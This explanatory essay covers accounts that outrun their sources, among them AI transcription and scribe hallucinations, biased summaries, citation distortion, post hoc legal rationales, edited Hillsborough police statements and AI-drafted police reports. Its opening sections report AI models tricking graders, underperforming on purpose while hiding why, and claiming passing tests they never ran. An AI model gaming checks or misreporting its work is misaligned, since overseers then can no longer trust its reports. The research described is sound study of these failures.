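Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, cheating is the better strategy for the main task. Denying it in the confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling the grader, but an honest confession can point to exactly how the model cheated, which is easy to verify. If the grader accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, confessing honestly earns more reward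 than denying the cheating.

The argument works best when the model knows what it did wrong and can show it. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a response to this argument, objects that checking a model's statement that "this is fine" can be as hard as checking the original work. According to the response, confessions should help with obvious cheating but help much less with far more capable AI systems, which could better predict which lies would go undetected.

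In OpenAI's results, nearly all the missed confessions came from models that had misunderstood an instruction or hadn't realised they had made a mistake. An agent that overclaims because it wrongly believes it has read everything may therefore repeat the claim in its confession. Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess honestly to whatever it is asked about but leave out problems the developers didn't think to ask about.

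In follow-up tests, training made the model more likely to admit that its misbehaviour had broken an instruction. Before training, it had often said it was unsure. But results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring too well.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that training models to admit factual mistakes also made them more likely to admit hidden goals in adversarial tests. Its own method trains an honest reporter in added parameters that stay switched off while the model does its main task, so this training can't change how the model does that task.

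Some newer models disclose problems more often without a separate confession. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, honest agents mentioned the faulty test in 55% of reports from models released before July 2026 and 87% of reports from later ones, according to an automatic keyword check. However, reporting a fault in somebody else's test may be easier than admitting to unfinished work.

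Changing the reports could help even if agents don't become more honest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claim of success for which the log contains no check. This would have flagged "All tests pass" when the agent had run no tests, but it wouldn't catch a check that tests the wrong thing. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and reported that it should start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. They propose that such a report state exactly what the agent tested and add that startup in the real program still needs to be checked. They haven't yet tested whether this would change what users do.

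## Poor sources and repeated retelling

An AI agent has a full transcript of its work when it writes its report. Many accounts are based on poorer sources, such as a recording with long silences or a news story based on a press release about a study. Even a writer who is shortening a good source can leave out the words that kept a claim within the evidence.

### Words that nobody spoke

OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text, sometimes adds sentences that the speaker never said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips from interviews with 437 people through it in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this roughly correctly, but then added a description of softened butter in a large mixing bowl. When the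 researchers ran the same clip again, the added text was instead about dipping sticks in egg wash.

The researchers used this instability to find inventions. They compared two runs of each clip, then checked by hand the clips whose transcripts differed and were longer than what the speaker had said. They confirmed inventions in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses any invention that Whisper repeated word for word in both runs.

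Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up relative or a false health condition. After one speaker described a call to the fire department, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". In another transcript, the story of Cinderella broke off with "Thank you for watching!", which sounds like the end of an online video.

Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper relies too heavily on predicting likely text, especially when the audio contains little speech. Pauses and other non-vocal stretches made up 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the audio from other speakers. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. Once the researchers accounted for pauses, the number of words and other characteristics, aphasia itself made no statistically significant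 difference. Among speakers with aphasia, clips with invented text were 42.4% non-vocal, compared with 40.6% for the other clips, so pauses can't be the whole explanation.

Products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no invented text for the 187 clips. The researchers had chosen those clips because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison favours the other products. By December 2023, after an update, Whisper produced invented text for only 12 of the clips.

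Later researchers have tested speech recognition on audio that contains no speech, where the only correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such clips. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% for the same version on a different set of clips. They cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's activations, which made it slightly less accurate on real speech.

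Newer models have the same problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files. A system trained to estimate how uncertain the signal was wrote text for only 4.5%. Invented words are therefore not an inevitable result of a poor recording, since developers can train software to write nothing when there is no speech.

### Clinical notes from recorded consultations

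AI scribes record a medical consultation and write the clinical note. Before approving 20 of these products for doctors in Ontario, a provincial agency gave every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical evaluators checked the notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the evaluators' comments in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

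Nine of the 20 scribes fabricated information. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had mentioned masses. Because the phrase is normal in clinical notes, a colleague would assume that somebody had checked for lumps. The claim is unsupported, in the terms used for the server engineer's report. Twelve scribes contradicted the recording by naming a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.

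The vendors produced the notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. The products may therefore do worse in a real clinic. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, and a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval.

Whether AI scribes write worse notes than people depends on which people they are compared with. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports a study in which 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who didn't know who had written each note preferred the clinicians' notes in all five cases. For a patient with back pain, the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' notes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. The gap was wider in recordings with background noise or a masked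 speaker.

*Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* found the opposite at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. In 49 real consultations, the scribe's notes were better than the clinicians' handwritten notes in 48 cases and equal in one. Serious inventions and omissions were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes.

The different working conditions probably explain much of this disagreement. The clinicians in the first study wrote from a recording, with no patient to look after, whereas those at Groote Schuur wrote their notes during ordinary work. The Groote Schuur comparison is therefore closer to the choice a busy hospital faces. Neither study tested what happens when a doctor corrects the scribe's draft, which is how scribes are supposed to be used.

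### Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

A summary has to leave something out, and the words that limit a claim are often the easiest to cut. In one trial, researchers concluded that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it called the drug safe although the researchers' conclusion hadn't mentioned safety.

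Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- replacing a statement about particular patients with one about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective")
- moving a result from the past tense to the present
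- turning a finding into a recommendation

The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and of some of the models' summaries of them, contained at least one such broad conclusion. For the last column, the researchers told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
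| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have backfired, and Peng and colleagues thought the same about telling a model to hide the answer. The instruction to be accurate didn't mention scope or tense, so another possible explanation is that models followed it by getting the drug and the disease right while still writing "is effective" for "was effective in this trial".

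The researchers also compared summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of 100 medical articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts didn't broaden the articles' conclusions significantly. On average, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', but the ratio ranged from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. Experts writing for other experts are a high standard for comparison, and university press officers might have done less well.

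The count includes some harmless changes. One model wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" a kind of irregular heartbeat, where the abstract had "did not". This counts as broadening the claim, but it would mislead few readers. The dulaglutide summary is more worrying because a doctor might act on it. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates don't describe current models.

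### From the paper to the news

People broadened scientific findings long before language models did, often in several steps. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

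| Exaggeration | Press releases | News, when the press release exaggerated | News, when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the hype that journalists usually get blamed for was already in the press releases that universities sent them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists approve these releases. The 2014 figures are only correlations. Some studies may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist could overstate the same finding independently. That seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as 86% against 10%, especially as journalists often work from press releases.

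The exaggeration may not have won the universities much more news coverage. News outlets covered 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that such claims later became less common, though the timing alone doesn't show that the earlier research caused the decline.

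Sumner and colleagues used a seven-point scale to measure the strength of causal claims. "Associated with" is at level 3, "might increase" at level 5 and "increases" at level 7. The invented example below moves up this scale in two steps.

| Text | Wording | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | In 40 mice with free access to rosemary extract, higher intake was associated with fewer bowel tumours after 12 weeks. | 3 |
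| Press release | Rosemary extract may protect against bowel tumours, a study in mice suggests. | 5 |
| AI summary of the press release | Rosemary extract prevents bowel cancer. | 7 |

The word "prevents" first appears in the AI summary, but the press release had already presented an association as a possible effect. The mice ate as much extract as they liked, so the association could have arisen because tumours reduced their appetite, even if rosemary had no effect. The press release also left out the number of mice and the 12 weeks. The AI summary then removed the word "may", did not mention that the study was in mice, and reported no cancer instead of fewer tumours.

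Someone who checked the summary only against the press release would notice that the summary left out the word "may" and any mention of mice, but couldn't tell that the study hadn't tested whether rosemary has any effect.

### Claims that citations turned into facts

Scientists can do the same thing to one another's work. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief appeared in 242 papers, connected by 675 citations.

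Ten papers contained the most relevant experimental data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these data. Researchers mostly didn't cite the other six, and nobody published a rebuttal of them. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers also ignored some of its own results.

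Some authors cited unfavourable data but misreported it. One study looked for the protein and its precursor in five patients. It found neither in three patients, and found them in only a few muscle fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirming the belief. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 chains of supporting citations, because each new paper can extend every chain that leads to the papers it cites. If 50 articles cite a review's misreading of a study, all 50 repeat the mistake, even if none of their authors has opened the study.

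Four review articles by one research group appeared in 95% of the citation chains, although they reported no new data. A reader who saw many papers state the belief could easily have mistaken the repetition for independent evidence.

Hedges also disappeared. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it to state as fact that the deposits come before other damage. The rosemary example lost its "may" in the same way, but here the citation made the new version look better supported.

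Greenberg's analysis shows that belief exceeded the evidence, but the belief could still be true. The analysis covers only one belief, so it can't show how common such distortions are. Greenberg also leaves open whether the authors were careless or acted deliberately, and only careless authors would have been confabulating.

Researchers have since used the method to find a similar problem in another field. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced claims about food and water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, looking for citation chains that ended in a document that gave no source for the claim or didn't make it at all.

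### AI assistants and the news

An AI assistant that uses news stories to answer a question adds another retelling. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC examined such answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

The EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common kind, found in 31% of answers. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had one in fewer than 25%. According to The Sofia Globe, 20% of answers had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

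Sourcing errors make the other errors harder to find. If an assistant credits a false claim to the BBC, a reader may believe it because of the BBC's reputation. A reader who checks may find an article with nothing on the subject, as can happen when following citations in Greenberg's network.

The assistants had improved over the year. An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers, and ASIS, an association of security professionals, gives the comparable later figure as 37%. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly. Companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to their current error rates.

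### What a better source would cure

Some errors are already in the source the writer receives. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. They repeated eight and ten of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, but only three and two of the ten in interpreting the clinician's. Perhaps the scribes could use the clinician's own words but depended on the interpreter for the patient's. Checking the notes against the interpreter's words would not catch these errors, though a better interpreter would prevent them.

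Other errors occur because the source is incomplete. The AI researcher Maxim Topaz told Federal Practitioner that an AI scribe can document only what somebody says aloud, so it misses anything a doctor notices during an examination but doesn't mention. Adding a camera can help. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with video and sound left out 10 of 2,160 details from simulated medication histories, but it recorded another 36 incorrectly. For example, it recorded a patient's prawn allergy as no known allergies, and replaced one of the two drugs in a combined medicine with a different one.

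The same limit applies to retelling. An assistant that read the rosemary abstract instead of the press release would at least see "associated with" and "40 mice". But Peters and Chin-Yee gave the models they tested the original abstracts, and most of them still broadened the conclusions. Lowering the temperature helped some of them more. At a temperature of zero, which makes a model's word choice as predictable as possible, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at the usual setting of 0.7.

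## Institutional pressure and reasons written after the decision

An account can also go beyond its source because an organisation requires an explanation. Suppose the server engineer's employer requires every incident report to name a root cause. Her log doesn't show one, but her manager can't close the ticket while that field is empty, so she writes "memory leak". She needn't intend to deceive anyone, and another engineer in her position might well do the same.

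Institutional pressure is strongest when the decision has already been made, the writer knows what the audience will accept, and the people who need the justification also control the record.

### Justifying a choice before and after making it

In a 1989 experiment, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their thoughts and positions on controversial political issues. Some expected to have to justify their positions to someone. Those who knew that person's views tended to move their stated positions towards them, while those who didn't thought in more complex ways and considered more objections. But people who had committed to a position before listing their thoughts mostly looked for ways to defend it.

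In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that expecting to justify a choice improves thinking mainly when people learn they will have to do so before they have formed a view. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy and how people reach their judgments, and hasn't revealed its own opinion. Timing matters because someone who hasn't yet chosen can prepare for a critic by looking for flaws and choosing differently. After the choice, backing down is embarrassing, so people put the same effort into defending it.

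A later review, Hall (2015), likewise reports that accountability can either reduce or amplify people's biases. *Do the Right Thing* tested professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

Organisations often have to explain themselves under the worst of these conditions. Lawsuits and inquiries come after the decision or disaster in question, when the people involved usually know what they are accused of and what would clear them.

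### Reasons that arrive too late

When somebody challenges a government decision in court, the government's lawyers may think of a better reason for it than the one officials gave. US courts generally refuse to consider the new reason. The rule comes from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a Supreme Court case about a utility holding company reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

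While the SEC considered successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, these shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no dishonesty, but it approved the plan only if the managers gave up those shares at cost plus 4% interest. The reason it gave was that principles already established by the courts forbade people in positions of trust from trading this way.

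The Supreme Court found that those principles didn't support the SEC's order. The SEC then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule, because managers largely control the timing of the process. The Court accepted that the SEC had broad powers to deal with abuses of that control. But the SEC hadn't relied on its experience when it made the order, so the Court wouldn't uphold the order on that basis and sent the case back.

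Appeal courts will uphold a lower court's correct result even if it was reached for the wrong reason, since they could have supplied the right reason themselves. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. Courts are stricter with agencies because Congress has given agencies certain judgments to make. If a court accepted a policy reason that the agency had never adopted, it would be making the agency's judgment for it.

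Justice Hugo Black objected that the Court was sending the case back only so the SEC could rewrite its opinion. According to Casebriefs' *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, the SEC re-examined the problem and reached the same result, and in 1947 the Supreme Court reversed a lower court's ruling against the agency. The second explanation may have stated what the SEC had thought all along, or it may have been a better defence of a result the agency didn't want to give up. The rule makes an agency officially adopt a reason and answer for it, but doesn't test whether that reason produced the decision.

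The Court applied the rule to an agency's own head in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal.* (2020). In September 2017, the acting secretary of homeland security ended DACA, a programme that protected about 700,000 immigrants from deportation, giving only one reason, that it was unlawful. Nine months later, her successor defended the same decision by adding that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it. The Court said the successor could elaborate on the original reason but could add new ones only by making a new decision. It called the rule a ban on post hoc rationalisations because "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

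Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the rule should apply only to lawyers' arguments. In a passage quoted on the legal blog Notice & Comment, he objected that it made little sense to exclude an official's explanation and then ask the same agency for another. The majority replied that people affected by a decision need to be able to respond to its reasons, which is difficult if those reasons keep changing. Both points are reasonable, but neither concerns what the officials were actually thinking. Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, doubted that such procedural rules could restrain the Trump administration.

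### A reason found before the announcement

An agency can satisfy the timing rule by writing its justification after it decides but before it announces the decision. The Supreme Court (2019) found roughly this in *Department of Commerce v. New York*.

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Ross gave this reason at the time of the decision, and the Supreme Court held that the decision was otherwise reasonable. But the evidence included more than 12,000 pages of internal documents that described a different sequence of events from the one Ross gave.

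Ross had started working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the immigration courts' office, neither of which enforces the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division became interested only after Ross himself contacted the attorney general. Its letter of request drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff. The Justice Department then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

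The Court accepted that officials may arrive with policies in mind and look for legal support, and that a decision can survive even if they had other, unstated reasons. But the only stated reason had played an insignificant part in this decision. The Court concluded that the reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. Five days after the ruling, the Justice Department announced that the census form would not include the question, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

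Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that political opponents can easily accuse officials of hidden motives. The majority agreed that such inquiries should be rare. The case is also a poor guide to how often courts would catch a contrived reason. Courts normally see only the record the agency supplies, and the original record in this case was incomplete.

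The documents showed that the stated reason didn't explain the decision, but they didn't show what did. The trial court said only that Ross's real reasons were unknown but had nothing to do with the Act. The case also didn't require a finding that everyone involved was lying. The policy director was a little like the speaking hemisphere of Gazzaniga's patient, since he was looking for a reason for a choice made elsewhere, but he knew he was doing so. Other officials may have sincerely believed that the data would help enforce the Act, even though this wasn't why Ross wanted the question.

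### The police statements after Hillsborough

In the census case, the internal documents survived and contradicted the official explanation. An organisation can also edit the documents.

On 15 April 1989, 97 Liverpool supporters were fatally injured in a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield. The police had opened a gate to relieve the crowd outside, and supporters had gone through a tunnel into pens that were already full. A public inquiry under Lord Justice Taylor therefore had to consider whether the police should have monitored the pens and closed the tunnel.

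South Yorkshire Police would normally have based its officers' statements on their pocket-book notes. Instead it collected handwritten recollections, at first on the basis that the force and its solicitors needed candid accounts. The solicitors and a team of officers then reviewed these recollections and changed many of them before they went to the inquiry. The force described the changes as removing opinion and leaving the facts.

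The Hillsborough Independent Panel's *Hillsborough Report 2012* (2012) found from letters between the force and its solicitors that the team also altered, deleted or qualified comments that were "unhelpful to the Force's case". The team discouraged words such as "chaotic" and deleted them if officers used them anyway. The panel identified 164 statements as substantively amended, and in 116 of them (71%) the amendments removed or changed comments unfavourable to the force. One of the 116 came from PC Brian Huckstepp, who had criticised how the police handled the disaster, according to the BBC's *Hillsborough papers*.

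The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, later had access to every account. In its *New Hillsborough report* (2025), the IOPC reported 327 amended accounts, nearly one in four and 133 more than the panel had found. The table shows how many of the amended accounts had each kind of comment changed or left alone.

| Subject of the comment | Removed or reworded | Left unchanged |
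|---|---|---|
| Senior officers, command and control (criticism) | 63 accounts | 49 accounts |
| Planning and tactics | 31 accounts | 13 accounts |
| Monitoring the pens or closing the tunnel | Every reference | None |

The editors left in a fair amount of criticism, so they weren't deleting everything that looked bad. The last row is the hardest to explain as a removal of opinion, because whether officers watched the pens or had ever closed the tunnel is a question of fact, and the answer bore directly on who was responsible.

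West Midlands Police, which gathered evidence for the inquiry and ran the criminal investigation, never interviewed the South Yorkshire officers and relied on their edited statements. Those statements agreed with South Yorkshire Police's case about the pens and the tunnel, partly because the same legal team had edited both. The public learned about the changes only eight years after the disaster.

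Some of the false accounts were lies. The match commander, David Duckenfield, has admitted that he lied when he told football officials that supporters had forced their way in. Others may have been sincere. The IOPC had the impression that a police union representative and a local MP, who both blamed supporters in the press, were repeating stories they had heard and not checked. A West Midlands detective had decided by July 1989 that alcohol was a key factor, and seems to have approached the criminal investigation with his mind made up about that. The IOPC thought he would have had a case to answer for gross misconduct, but found no sign that anyone had told him to blame supporters.

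The motives of the people who edited the statements are harder to establish. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, who reviewed the evidence in 1998, thought the editing was "at worst" an error of judgement that came from an understandable desire to protect the force. The IOPC concluded that the force had deliberately tried to deflect blame. The IOPC's conclusion is better supported, because the same facts disappeared from the officers' statements and from the force's submission, and the force again played them down when it sued other organisations for contributions to compensation. But a deliberate strategy at the top doesn't show what each editor believed. Someone who deleted "chaotic" may have thought that opinions don't belong in a statement, or may have wanted to protect his superiors, or both, and the deletion would look the same in each case.

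The officers' signatures don't settle it either. One officer said he was depressed and had post-traumatic stress at the time, and wouldn't otherwise have agreed to the changes. Another hadn't realised how much of his statement had been cut.

The IOPC also found that editing the accounts was not in itself misconduct. As long as the force didn't actively mislead anyone, it had no duty to volunteer evidence against itself. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would change this by requiring public officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations. It would also create criminal offences for breaching that duty and for misleading the public, according to Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons* (2026).

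The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a delay over whether it would cover the intelligence services. Lawless (2026) reported in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that it will cover them, with a secure process for sensitive information. She expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks, but PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) still called it a bill on 29 October.

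A duty of candour should work best on people who know what they are leaving out. A detective who believes that drink caused a disaster doesn't think he is hiding anything, so the threat of prosecution may not change what he writes. The duty could still help if it gets the unedited statements to someone who doesn't share his view.

### Hypotheses chosen after the results

Researchers also know that journals have tended to favour positive findings. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") for presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if it had been made beforehand.

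Suppose a treatment does nothing and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes. The chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researchers then present that outcome as the one the trial was designed to test, readers will mistake a chance result for a successful prediction. The researchers may not be lying. Once they know a result, it can seem to have been obvious all along, and they may misremember what they expected, as people do with much more memorable things.

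Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses or outcomes before they collect the data, which creates a dated record to check their later claims against. Leading medical journals have required this for clinical trials since 2005. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the trials published before 2000, when registration became standard for them, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) afterwards. Other changes over the same period may explain part of this fall, but it is what one would expect if researchers had previously been free to choose their main outcome late.

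However, registration doesn't ensure that anyone reads the record. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks from October 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those the researchers had specified in advance. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added 5.4 new outcomes without saying they were new.

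The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that allow researchers to change outcomes as long as they disclose and explain the change. Researchers can have good reasons for a change, such as a measurement that proves unworkable. COMPare could show that the papers didn't disclose the changes, but not whether the researchers had made them after seeing the results or had lost track of their own plans.

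Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared psychology papers of this kind, called Registered Reports, with ordinary ones. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap. But the format also removes much of the pressure to find positive results, since researchers no longer need them to get published.

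### AI as the writer of the official account

Police forces have begun to use language models to draft reports. Draft One, which the body-camera maker Axon introduced in 2024, writes a narrative from a camera's audio for the officer to edit and sign. It has the same weaknesses as other systems that work from recordings. When police in Heber City, Utah, were testing AI report-writing software, one draft said that an officer had turned into a frog, because a microphone had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. That mistake is obvious, but an invented detail that made a search sound lawful would be much easier to miss.

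A police report often has to justify a stop, an arrest or the use of force to people who will judge it by a known legal standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One, an AI tool for writing police reports, didn't keep its original drafts, so nobody could later tell which words came from the software and which from the officer. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police to disclose when they used AI to help write a report and to keep the first draft.

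Keeping the AI draft would show what the officer changed, just as the original Hillsborough statements showed later changes. But those statements were the officers' own recollections. An AI draft comes before the officer has written anything, so it can't show what the officer would have remembered without reading it. Witnesses in Zaragoza's experiments came to remember details they had invented, and an officer might similarly come to remember details from a fluent draft.

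In November 2025, federal judge Sara Ellis described a more extreme case in an opinion on immigration agents' use of force in Chicago. Body-camera footage showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a use-of-force report, giving it only a brief sentence about the encounter and several images. Ellis wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the footage.

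One sentence and a few images can't support a full narrative of why force was necessary. The model probably filled in the rest with what such reports usually say, which tends to justify force. This could happen without anyone asking it to favour the agent, just as rewarding AI agents for apparent success can lead to false reports without anyone asking for them. The agent may have wanted a convenient story or just wanted to finish the paperwork, and we can't tell which from the request alone. Ellis said only that ChatGPT might explain the inaccuracies, and agents can write inaccurate reports without it.

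AI can also help to justify another program's decisions. Suppose a bank uses a complicated model to decide on loans, and a regulator asks how it works. The bank can train a second, simpler model to imitate the first and present the second model's rules as the explanation. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization* (2019) that a dishonest company could search for a simple model that agrees with most of the original decisions but looks much fairer. They demonstrated this on data about income and criminal reoffending.

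An invented example shows how little disagreement this takes. Out of 100 men and 100 women, the bank's model approves 60 men and 40 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The simple model rejects eight of the approved men and accepts eight of the rejected women, so it approves 52 men and 48 women, a gap of only 4 points. The two models still agree on 184 of the 200 applicants, so the bank can truthfully report that its explanation matches 92% of its decisions. But the explanation is wrong about eight women the bank rejected, who are among the people with the most reason to ask why.

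Aïvodji and colleagues describe a company that does this on purpose. An analyst could send the regulator the same rules and the same 92% in good faith, after trying several simple models, assuming that the ones with a large gap were poor imitations, and choosing the one that seemed most sensible.

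## Checking an account against a record

A regulator who doubted the bank's explanation could compare it with the original model's decision on each applicant. A reviewer can similarly check each claim in any account against its source, if the source is available.

### Scoring a report

Suppose the server engineer sends her managers a longer report:

> Errors began on the payments page at 14:02. I restarted the server at 14:20, and the errors stopped a minute later. The server stayed up throughout. A memory leak caused the errors, and I have fixed it. No customer lost money.

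The reviewer starts by splitting the report into claims that can be right or wrong separately. This report has ten, four of them in the second sentence: she restarted the server, she did so at 14:20, the errors stopped, and they stopped a minute later. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

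Next, the reviewer looks for the part of the record that bears on each claim. A reviewer who looks in the wrong place will mark supported claims as unsupported. Min and colleagues' raters did this with a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia had this information on its page about the newspaper but not on its page about Arbore.

The reviewer then labels the claims. The log supports the first six. It contradicts the claim that the server stayed up and, if the log is complete, it also contradicts the claim of a fix. The claims about a memory leak and customers' money are unsupported. Many automated checkers merge "contradicted" and "unsupported" into "not supported", so they treat a possible memory leak the same as a false statement about the restart.

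Finally, the reviewer lists the important facts in the log and counts how many the report includes. Suppose there are eight, and the report includes four: when the errors began, where they occurred, the restart and the recovery. It omits that 312 payments failed, that the restart signed out every user, that the same errors had occurred a week earlier, and that a colleague had installed an update at 13:55.

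This gives two scores, which researchers usually call precision and recall:

support = supported claims / all claims = 6/10 = 60%

coverage = important facts included / all important facts = 4/8 = 50%

A report can score well on support and badly on coverage, or the reverse. "I restarted the server at 14:20" scores 100% for support but only 12.5% for coverage. If the engineer listed all eight facts and added twelve guesses, her report would score 100% for coverage but 40% for support. Researchers often combine the scores using the harmonic mean, 2 × support × coverage / (support + coverage), which is low if either score is low. The original report's combined score is 55%, and the one-sentence report's is 22%.

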